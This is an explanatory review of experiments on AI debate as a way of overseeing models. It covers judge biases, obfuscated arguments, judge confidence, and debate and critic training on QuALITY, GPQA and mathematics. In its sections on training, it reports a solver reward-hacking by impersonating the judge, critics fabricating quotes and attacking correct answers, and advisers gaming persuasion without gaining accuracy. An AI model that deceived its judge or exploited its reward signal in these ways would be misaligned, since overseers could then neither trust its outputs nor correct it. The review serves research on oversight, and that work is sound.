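Liu and colleagues also selected the rewritten debates for their effect. Six models judged each one in advance, and a debate qualified only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure what a debater could achieve by testing its rhetoric on models first, which a system under training might effectively do. They don't measure the effect of ordinary long-windedness or jargon.

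Average accuracy was about 51% in both the manipulated and the original debates. The techniques didn't change it because they helped the true side as often as the false one. If only dishonest debaters used them, accuracy would fall by about nine points. If both sides used them, the effects might cancel out, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

An accuracy of 51% also means the debates hadn't helped judges find the culprit even before any manipulation. The judges knew the story only from the debaters' accounts, and the innocent suspect was a tempting choice. Judges who can't tell which case is stronger have little except style to base a decision on. The same techniques might matter less where a single quotation can settle the question, as it often does on QuALITY.

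Judges who were familiar with the bias exploited in a debate were no less likely than other judges to choose the side that exploited it (odds ratio 1.00, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.14). Judges were also poor at noticing manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% reported some biased arguing in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the original ones.

Only 30% of participants correctly named the side that had used the technique. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have helped them resist it, or people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased when asked. They were about as accurate as everyone else at identifying the culprit (52% versus 51%). The side that used the technique was right half of the time, so distrusting it led people away from the truth as often as towards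 it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But all debates about a given story used the same speaking order, and the true side spoke first for two of the four stories. Those two stories may have been easier, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order mattered.

### Confident falsehoods and model judges

Agarwal and Khanna (2025) studied how a confident style affects models acting as judges in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. On questions from TruthfulQA, one copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone, another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, and a third chose between them. Neither debater could reply to the other. For example, when asked whether sharks can get cancer, the persuasive debater answered, "Absolutely not. Sharks possess a unique immune system." They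 tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and varied the length limit from 30 to 300 words.

Agarwal and Khanna wanted a measure that counts confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones. If $c_i$ is the judge's confidence on question $i$, and $w_i$ is 1 when the judge picks the false answer and 0 otherwise, their measure is

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

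Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 of 100 questions. If it is equally confident in every answer, its score is 30%. If its confidence averages 0.8 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong, its score falls to about 24%. A judge therefore gets a better (lower) score when it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Most of the models scored best when the limit on argument length was between 90 and 120 words. Very short arguments may not have given the judge enough to tell fact from assertion, while longer ones left more room for rhetoric. Most models also did worse on ordinary questions than on those TruthfulQA's creators designed to trick models.

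In Agarwal and Khanna's experiment, the false side was always the forceful one, so a judge might have picked the false answer because of its tone or because the judge shared the misconception. Telling these apart would have required a forceful defence of the truth. Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence that style itself matters, though they concern people and a different kind of question.

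### Arguments too long to check

An honest opponent can correct for the judge's biases only by finding the flaw in the false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this can fail. In their experiments, people debated physics questions about things like floating icebergs and a ball on a string. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that neither side knew how to find. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

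They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose that a dishonest debater claims the number is prime and divides the claim into two parts:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

At least one part is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. In the prime-counting game from the original proposal, Bob could always identify the wrong half because he could count the primes. Here the honest debater has to guess, and if the two sides keep dividing the range, they will almost certainly end with a small stretch that contains no factor.

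The honest debater offers a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that the proof contains a mistake somewhere but can't say where, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides. If the judge trusts long arguments that nobody has refuted, the dishonest debater can win, but if the judge rejects them, some correct arguments lose too. Checking a few steps at random won't settle the matter either, because a judge who checks 20 steps out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of finding a single error.

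A judge could avoid being misled by this example by learning that testing a number for primality is much easier than factoring it, so Barnes and Christiano don't think it would defeat debate in practice. The physics questions worried them more, because they could construct such arguments for every question they studied and found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is certainly or probably true if their answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. After enough repetitions, a debater with a false answer has probably made several false claims that each look reasonable, without knowing which ones are false.

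Barnes and Christiano show that this strategy exists, but they give no figures for how often it fooled judges, so their work is less informative about how much it lowers accuracy. The strategy probably matters more for a long derivation in physics or chemistry than for a short story, because the derivation has more places to hide an error. GPQA would therefore be a more natural place to look for it than QuALITY.

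In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose different rules. One debater, the prover, still divides the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to name the false one. Suppose exactly one of 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can honestly give each claim a 99% chance of being true. Those probabilities imply one expected error, which is enough to warn the judge that the conclusion may not follow. The prover gains nothing from an error that neither debater can locate.

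The proposal includes a mathematical proof but no experiment with judges. In a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau noted that the guarantee assumes arguments are stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities of individual claims must not overturn the conclusion. An argument such as a proof, in which every step has to hold, may not meet that condition. The new rules also remove counter-arguments, which were supposed to make debate work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists restoring them without bringing back obfuscation as an open problem.

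### Do several judges make fewer mistakes?

If judges make different mistakes, a vote can correct some of them. When three judges are each right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P_3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three judges are each right 88% of the time, their majority vote would be right 96% of the time. Khan and colleagues saw about this much improvement when they combined their human judges' verdicts. If each judge is right 61% of the time, the majority is right only 66% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, perhaps because they share a false belief, voting lowers accuracy to 35%.

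Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of human judges in groups of about three. The accuracy of the majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant, and the accuracies after the debate were the highest of any human protocol in the experiment. But most of the improvement came from the debate. Individual judges in the same data were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added between one and four points, roughly what the formula predicts.

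Discussion didn't measurably improve people's accuracy. When groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, a person discussed the debate with two models that defended opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase wasn't significant.

Panels of models did worse when every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, with true and false beliefs assigned by prompt. Forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The drop came from panels in which most judges had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When the judges didn't have to agree, a judge in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (26% versus 18%). Increasing the panel from three judges to seven didn't help.

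Mixed panels looked more promising. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven judges running on a range of models from 58.3% to 64.3%, while it slightly lowered the accuracy of seven identical judges. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority also became more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. This fits the assumption behind the formula, since copies of one model tend to share their errors. But Carro and colleagues also gave the mixed judges different demographic profiles, which may explain some of the benefit. They didn't test voting in mixed panels, which would have tested the idea most directly.

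Another remedy would be to tell judges what to look for. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But most of the people who relied on physical evidence had judged the two easier stories, and on one of those stories they did slightly worse than the others. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges. Recchia and colleagues supplied similar help in the form of research questions, which made no difference overall.

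### When is a judge's confidence informative?

A supervisor could also discard verdicts that the judge isn't sure of. Carro and colleagues found that, for people who had read debates, keeping only verdicts with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0% but left only 28% of the verdicts. The same approach would have failed in some other experiments.

| Experiment | Questions | Were confident judges more accurate? |
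|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories from QuALITY | Yes, especially in debates |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | Yes, but a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | Confidence matched accuracy better in debate than in consultancy, but judges were overconfident in both |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | No, the most confident judges were right less than half of the time |
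| Recchia and colleagues | Law, surgery and Lojban | Research raised confidence in both right and wrong answers from the model |
| Agarwal and Khanna | TruthfulQA | Usually, but one model stayed confident when it was wrong |

Confidence is useful only if whatever makes the judge confident also tends to be present when the answer is right. A simple model makes the comparison easier. Suppose that a share $e$ of confident verdicts rest on evidence that settles the question, and that the rest rest on style or a hunch and are right half of the time. The accuracy of confident verdicts is then

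$$A_{\text{confident}} = e + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + e)$$

By this measure, evidence settled about 88% of the confident verdicts in Khan and colleagues' static debates, where 94% of those verdicts were right. The figure is 50% for the most confident verdicts in Carro and colleagues' experiment and zero in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It is higher where judges could better check what they read. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotes from the QuALITY texts, while Carro and colleagues' judges read competing statements about science with no source to consult. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, both sides interpreted the same facts and the wrong suspect seemed plausible. The more confident judges in that experiment were even slightly more likely to choose the manipulated side (p = 0.048).

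Practice may also explain some of the difference. Khan and colleagues' judges completed a calibration exercise and judged many debates. Liu and colleagues' judges had one practice round and made a single decision. They received a bonus for being right but none for stating their confidence accurately. No experiment has varied training and the quality of the evidence separately.

Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that an opponent can improve judges' confidence estimates as well as their accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the truth, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25 under the usual definition. Judges would therefore have scored better in consultancies by always saying 50%, while after debates they did slightly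 better than that. With nobody to object, a persuasive adviser in a consultancy can make a judge surer of a false answer, and Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive advisers also lowered accuracy.

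## Does training models to win debates make judges more accurate?

The original proposal is about debaters trained on a judge's verdicts until neither can win more often by changing its strategy, but few experiments have trained language models this way. In one of two experiments on QuALITY, judge accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved, while in the other, only training the judge produced a clear gain. In two 2026 experiments on mathematics, debate training made models' answers more accurate, but critics also learned to exploit the judge.

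### What selecting arguments can't test

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by picking the best of 16 arguments, but this method can only choose among arguments that the model already writes. If a model uses a misleading trick in one argument out of 10,000, a batch of 16 contains it about 0.16% of the time. Reinforcement learning can make a rare trick common, because every win with the trick makes the model more likely to use it again. It can do the same for useful behavior, such as looking for the decisive quote. Judges become more accurate only if training helps the debater with the correct answer more than it helps the opponent.

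Training against a judge can also make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used self-play to train a model on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with a model judge that had no answer key. The judge passed 72% of answers before training and 94% after, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it could have reached at most 80 points, and it reached 74. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the limit is five points. The danger is therefore greatest on questions that the model mostly gets wrong, where supervision matters most. Debate is meant to reduce this danger by rewarding an opponent for pointing out errors that the judge would miss.

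### Anthropic's experiment with Claude 2

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described an early attempt to train models to win debates in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters and the judge all started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. They trained on 1,586 two-option QuALITY questions, and Radhakrishnan tested them on 500 others. The judge couldn't see the story and was told to trust only verified quotes. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

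The reward for each argument came from the judge's scores (logits) for the two answers. If the judge gives them the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r_A = \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad r_B = -r_A$$

When the judge is 80% sure of answer A, the argument for A gets a reward of 1.39 and the argument for B gets −1.39. One model wrote both arguments, so it learned from the winning and losing sides of every debate. The judge trained on the correct answers. For comparison, a second judge trained on the same questions without reading any arguments.

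| Stage of training | Judge that reads the arguments | Judge that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rise from 73% to 78% came from training the judge, since each figure in the middle column averages over all the debaters, weak and strong. The second judge didn't improve on new questions, so the first had probably learned something about weighing arguments. But it learned this from the answer key, which wouldn't exist for questions nobody can answer. A judge would have to learn on questions with known answers and then apply the skill to questions without them, and Radhakrishnan proposed testing that next.

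Training made the debaters more persuasive. Their Elo ratings rose, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them and thought the debater had become better at finding evidence. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to the debaters' ratings. He suggested that the models may not have been capable enough. When one debater was stronger than the other, its advantage strongly affected whether the judge was right. The trained judge did better in these mismatches but still made many mistakes.

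The experiment had no consultancy baseline. Without seeing any arguments, the judge scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, whereas the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 48% on its own. The wording of the options may have given some answers away, which would leave less room for debate to improve accuracy.

### Self-play with a fixed judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, kept the judge fixed and trained only the debaters. They used hard QuALITY questions and two-turn debates, with both sides writing at the same time.

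Arnesen and colleagues first had to train the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. Without further training, it was overconfident and agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half of the time. They fine-tuned it on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. They trained it to reproduce the human judges' verdicts and confidence, even though about 10% of those verdicts were wrong. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and improved the calibration of its confidence, which the debaters' training depended on.

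The debater was a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, that could read a whole story. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches, most by GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 sampling and the rest by human debaters. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, taught it the format of a debate and how to quote. They mixed in 1,716 ordinary examples to keep it from forgetting how to follow other instructions.

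The model then debated copies of itself. In each debate, one side wrote two alternative opening speeches and the other wrote one, which produced two versions of the first turn. In each version, the first side then wrote two alternatives for its second speech. The judge read the four resulting debates and stated its confidence in each. The reward for a second speech was the confidence from its own debate, and the reward for an opening speech was the average from the two debates that followed from it. If one opening led to confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and the other to 0.4 and 0.2, their rewards would be 0.6 and 0.3.

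These pairs of speeches were the data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Standard DPO records only which text is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, by converting the rewards $r_0$ and $r_1$ into a target preference:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-7(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

Rewards of 0.6 and 0.3 give a target of 89%, whereas 0.46 and 0.44 give about 53%, so a trivial difference hardly affects the model. Training then adjusts the model's own preference to match the target:

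$$P_\theta(y_0 \succ y_1) = \sigma\!\left(0.5\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model now writes speech $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability before this stage. For a target of 89%, the expression in brackets has to reach 4.2, so the ratio of the first speech's probability to the second's must grow about 67-fold ($e^{4.2} \approx 67$). Measuring the change from the starting model keeps training from distorting the model's language more than the judge's preferences justify.

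The researchers did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs from both sides of 1,252 questions. The debaters learned only from the confidence of a judge trained on people's verdicts, never from the answer key, so the same procedure could in principle run on questions without known answers.

### Better debaters, but not better advisers

On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the version that had only imitated speeches (p < 0.000001). The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy in debates averaged 77% across all versions.

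The p-value is too small to come from one debate per question. A four-point gain is about 17 of 433 verdicts, and even if every changed verdict had gone from wrong to right, a standard test would give p ≈ 0.00002. The test probably counts several debates per question, which makes it strong evidence of a gain on these questions but weaker evidence of a gain on questions about other stories.

Judge accuracy improved on harder questions as well as easy ones. Arnesen and colleagues asked the imitation-trained model which answer it would prefer to defend, and it chose the correct one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% on the rest, and accuracy rose with debater skill in both groups. For debate training to discourage a model's own wrong answers, the judge must be right more than 50% of the time on the second group, as it was here. However, the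 experiment assigned the sides, so it didn't test whether the model would switch answers.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained advisers to persuade the judge without an opponent. Self-play training raised the share of cases in which the judge accepted the adviser's answer from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear change. Changes in the arguments may explain why. After self-play, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The adviser quoted less, although that trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. Repetition can make a false answer sound as convincing as a true one, so an adviser that relies on it wins more often without helping the judge.

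Training had also tailored the advisers' arguments to one particular judge. When GPT-4o replaced the trained GPT-4-Turbo judge, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the advisers. Competition seems to have pushed debaters towards arguments that persuade judges more generally. It is less clear that rebuttals contributed, because judges did almost as well when they read two advisers' speeches side by side.

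Llama 3 8B is a much weaker model than GPT-4-Turbo, so the debaters' only real advantage was that they could read the story. The experiment shows that a capable judge can benefit from trained debaters who have information it lacks. Debaters who reason better than the judge might mislead it in ways that an 8-billion-parameter model can't.

### Does an opponent prevent reward hacking?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on mathematics. Kenton also led the 2024 experiments with untrained debaters on nine tasks. The baseline was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model rather than a person scores the outputs. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model in training earns higher scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

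A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. It could solve about 67% of the problems, slightly more than the solver at the start, but the solver soon overtook it. In the baseline, the judge read only the solution. In debate, it also read a critique by a second copy of the solver. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes were for "correct", the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The solver and critic trained at the same time. A third version replaced the judge with the answer key to estimate how well the solver could do with perfect feedback.

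| Source of the reward | Solver's best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at one problem as independent. They give more weight to the finding that debate kept the solver's accuracy near its peak later in training, while with the baseline accuracy fell even as reward kept rising. Someone training a model without an answer key can't see the peak and stop there, so a method that holds its gains is more useful than the two-point improvement suggests.

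Judge accuracy itself could be misleading here because most solutions were correct. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{s\,(1-s)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of incorrect solutions it accepts, $c$ is the share of all solutions that are correct, and $s$ is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 65 correct and 6 incorrect ones is right 84% of the time and has an MCC of 0.60. If the solver then learns to get 74 correct and 20 incorrect solutions accepted, accuracy falls only to 79%, but the MCC drops to 0.34.

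The judge's MCC fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in debate. This suggests that debate training kept the judge from getting worse, which is a weaker result than making it more accurate. Slower training may explain part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even without a critic, so a baseline trained at the same pace would make a fairer comparison.

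The transcripts suggest that the critic changed what the solver learned. In the baseline, the solver began inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. During the same training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't start impersonating the judge or the critic.

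Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and peak accuracy returned to about its usual level with and without a critic. They call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal a model has learned.

### Critics who exploit the judge

Debate training can also reward the critic for misleading the judge. In early runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote more and more and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long answers. In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The main results therefore depend on a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique, which may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

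Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. They often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because they received a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over wording and called minor points catastrophic.

This got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. Critics made up quotes from the solution and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, even though the replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference.

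In a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, another team found that the critic dominated more completely. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The debates used the harder problems from MATH, a dataset of competition questions, and the judge's decision about the solution determined both sides' rewards. With this weak judge, the solver became more accurate than when it trained without a critic, but less accurate than when it trained on the answer key. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, the methods gave similar results.

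In the four-turn version, the weak judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often agreed at first that a solution seemed correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that the solver kept improving while the judge got worse, but the solver learns from how its attempts at the same problem compare. Imagine that 70% of solutions are correct and that the judge accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the others. Its accuracy is

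$$0.70 \times 0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.95 = 42.5\%$$

which is worse than a coin toss. Yet a correct solution still wins four times as often as an incorrect one, so the solver has a reason to get the answer right. Judge accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether debate will train a good solver, and a good solver is no evidence that the judge's verdicts are reliable.

The second experiment is less conclusive than the one by Kenton and colleagues. It compared the methods using a single random seed, and the team had refined the debate prompts more than the baseline prompts. The Qwen model could also solve most of the problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to weaken the model by limiting how much it could write, and they chose harder problems to avoid doing the same.

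Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, which they compare to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. In their plan, the critic matters only for its effect on training, because developers keep only the solver's first answer once a model is in use. That reasoning doesn't cover someone who wants to read a debate before accepting an answer, because the trained critic would object to good answers too.

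It is also unclear how much training the critic needs. Kenton and colleagues cite best-of-N experiments in which adding a critic helped but optimising it added little. In their own preliminary runs, however, an untrained critic was no better than no critic.

### From mathematics to stories and science

Neither mathematics experiment included QuALITY, GPQA or human judges. The judges in both experiments saw all the material the debaters had, and the stronger judge could solve many of the problems itself. A judge who hasn't read a story can't check a critic's claims in these ways. Verified quotes would stop a critic from inventing passages, but not from exaggerating the importance of a real one.

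GPQA is closer to mathematics, since the judge sees the whole question and each question has a fixed answer. But many of its questions require specialist knowledge that a judge can't derive. Kenton and colleagues also found it hard to train a model to convince a judge of the truth. They trained a critic on the answer key and rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict. A debater who knows the answer to a chemistry question could have the same difficulty learning to convince a judge that can't work it out.

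## How do the answer options and the layout of the debate change the result?

In most debate experiments on QuALITY and GPQA, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is always correct. This is easier than judging an open question, where both debaters could be wrong. The layout of the debate has usually mattered less than the answer options. Judges do better when they see evidence for both answers, but further rounds and rebuttals added little with 2023 and 2024 models.

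### From four options to two

Cutting the answer options from four to two raises the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 50%, which leaves less room for a debate to improve the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, and a debate raises the share it knows to 40%. Accuracy rises from 47.5% to 55% with four options, but only from 65% to 70% with two. An experiment with two options therefore needs about twice as many questions to detect the same improvement in what the judge knows.

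Having only two options also makes a refutation more powerful, because a debater who proves the opponent's answer wrong has also proved their own answer right, even without any evidence for it. With four options, the same proof would leave three possible answers.

The difficulty of the shortened question depends on which distractor remains. Imagine a question with three distractors, two of which a layperson can rule out at a glance. A judge who sees all four options can narrow them to two and then has a 50% chance. If the experimenters keep only the most tempting distractor, the chance is still 50%. If they keep one at random, the judge can rule it out two times in three, so accuracy without any debate becomes

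$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 83\%$$

Debate could then add at most 17 points instead of 50.

Khan and colleagues cut the QuALITY questions to two options. They dropped questions with an option such as "all of the above", which makes no sense as one of two rival answers, and questions that readers thought needed little context. Kenton and colleagues reused these questions with their tempting distractors but picked distractors at random for GPQA, so their two datasets differ in the type of distractor as well as in whether the debaters have a text hidden from the judge. Debate's larger benefit on QuALITY may come partly from the harder distractors. Comparing GPQA with GPQA-extractive should avoid this problem, since both start from the same questions.

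### Questions without options

People rarely ask an AI to choose from a list of prepared answers. In a single-author company preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave models the same 79 GPQA Diamond questions with and without answer options. A panel of five models graded the free responses. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's fell from 91% to 77%.

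Without answer options, models can't make lucky guesses, which can explain most of the fall in average accuracy. A model that guesses whenever it can't solve a question must solve about 55% of the questions to score 66% with four options. Without options, it would score 55%, not far above the actual average of 51%. The same calculation predicts 88% for the best model, which scored 77%. That model probably used the options for more than guessing, perhaps by checking its work against them.

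Without options, every model got the same 10 of the 79 questions wrong, or 12.7% (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 22.0%). With options this almost never happened, partly because models can guess the right one by luck. If ten models guess independently among four options, there is a 94% chance that at least one is right. Some of the ten questions may have doubtful answer keys, and others may be ambiguous without their options, so they may not all be too hard for the models.

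Chen didn't run debates, but notes that these failures limit any method that ends by selecting one of the models' answers, including debate. If every model is wrong on a share $\beta$ of the questions, then

$$A \le 1 - \beta$$

The ceiling here is 87.3%. It is 100% when the experimenters give one side the correct answer.

Two debaters would reach this ceiling only if one of them were right whenever any model was. Suppose they manage this, with the best model (right 77% of the time) facing an average one (right 51% of the time). Both are then right on about 41% of the questions, exactly one on 46% and neither on 13%. If the judge picks the right side in a share $q$ of the disputes where one side is right, accuracy is

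$$A = 0.41 + 0.46\,q$$

A judge who picks the right side 88% of the time, as people did in the QuALITY debates of Khan and colleagues, would score about 81%, only four or five points better than accepting every answer from the best model. A judge who picked the right side less than 78% of the time would do worse than accepting every answer.

On the other 13% of questions, both debaters defend wrong answers, so the judge can't pick the right one. The debate can still expose both answers as flawed, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistake. The judge can act on this only if the rules allow a verdict of "neither". Otherwise the more persuasive wrong answer wins, and training on the verdicts would reward it.

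Refuting one answer proves less about the other when both can be wrong. Suppose the judge starts by giving each debater's answer a 40% chance of being right, with a 20% chance that neither is. If one debater then proves the other's answer wrong, the chance that the remaining answer is right rises to 40/60, or about 67%. It would rise to 100% if one of the two answers had to be right.

Elasky and colleagues asked the judge whether a single answer was correct. This avoids part of the problem because one of the two verdicts is always right. But a judge that correctly rejects an answer still has no answer to the question.

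### An official answer against an invented one

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* describes a debate format between multiple choice and free response. The researchers removed the incorrect options from multiple-choice questions and had one model defend the official answer. They told the other model that this answer was wrong, and it had to invent and defend an alternative. This spared models from defending an obviously wrong option. The researchers kept the official answer because they worried that the judge's biases would matter more if both sides were wrong.

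In the main experiment, eleven models debated 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping roles, for a total of 5,500 debates. GPT-4o judged without knowing which answer was official. It could name a winner or ask for another round, up to five, and the official answer won if the debate was still undecided. Each model's score was the number of debates it won.

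These scores rank the models by how well they argue. They don't measure judge accuracy, because a model gets the same credit for persuading the judge of a false answer as of a true one. When Mistral 7B defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, a much stronger model, it won only 10% of the time. The researchers treat this as evidence that the method can identify the better model, but it also means the judge accepted the invented answer in 90% of those debates. Those verdicts were wrong unless some of the invented answers were also correct.

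The share of debates won by the official answer would be hard to interpret as a measure of judge accuracy, because the rule for undecided debates favours that answer and the debaters are usually unequal. The two sides also receive different instructions, which Khan and colleagues advise against because a difference in the debaters' behaviour could reveal the right answer to the judge. GPT-4o's own score of 72% is not directly comparable, because it comes from the original multiple-choice questions, which are a different task.

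The design is more useful for exposing memorised answers. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the test questions, its multiple-choice score rose from 50% to 82%, but it did worse in debates.

### Quotes and argument length

Khan and colleagues ran debates and consultancies with verified quotes alone, arguments alone, or both, using GPT-4-Turbo to argue and to judge. Accuracy was highest with quotes alone and lowest with arguments alone, which suggests that the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues still used both in their main experiment because people find that format more natural to read. Ordinary GPQA questions can't use a quotes-only format because they come with no text to quote.

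Longer arguments also gave debaters an advantage with a model judge. In a small tournament on 291 questions, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and those that wrote more earned higher Elo ratings. This made other improvements hard to measure because, for example, debaters that revised their drafts after criticism won more often but also wrote more. The tournament measured persuasiveness, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes when both sides write more.

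People seem less affected by length. One trial, with 578 judgments on 32 questions, used arguments of either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words. Human accuracy in static debates stayed within the same narrow range as in the other trials. In the survey of 16 judges, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge, and 38% saw no difference.

### More rounds

When Khan and colleagues extended debates to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, even though extra rounds should give an honest debater more chances to expose a lie. GPT-4-Turbo stayed accurate in longer debates, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second round.

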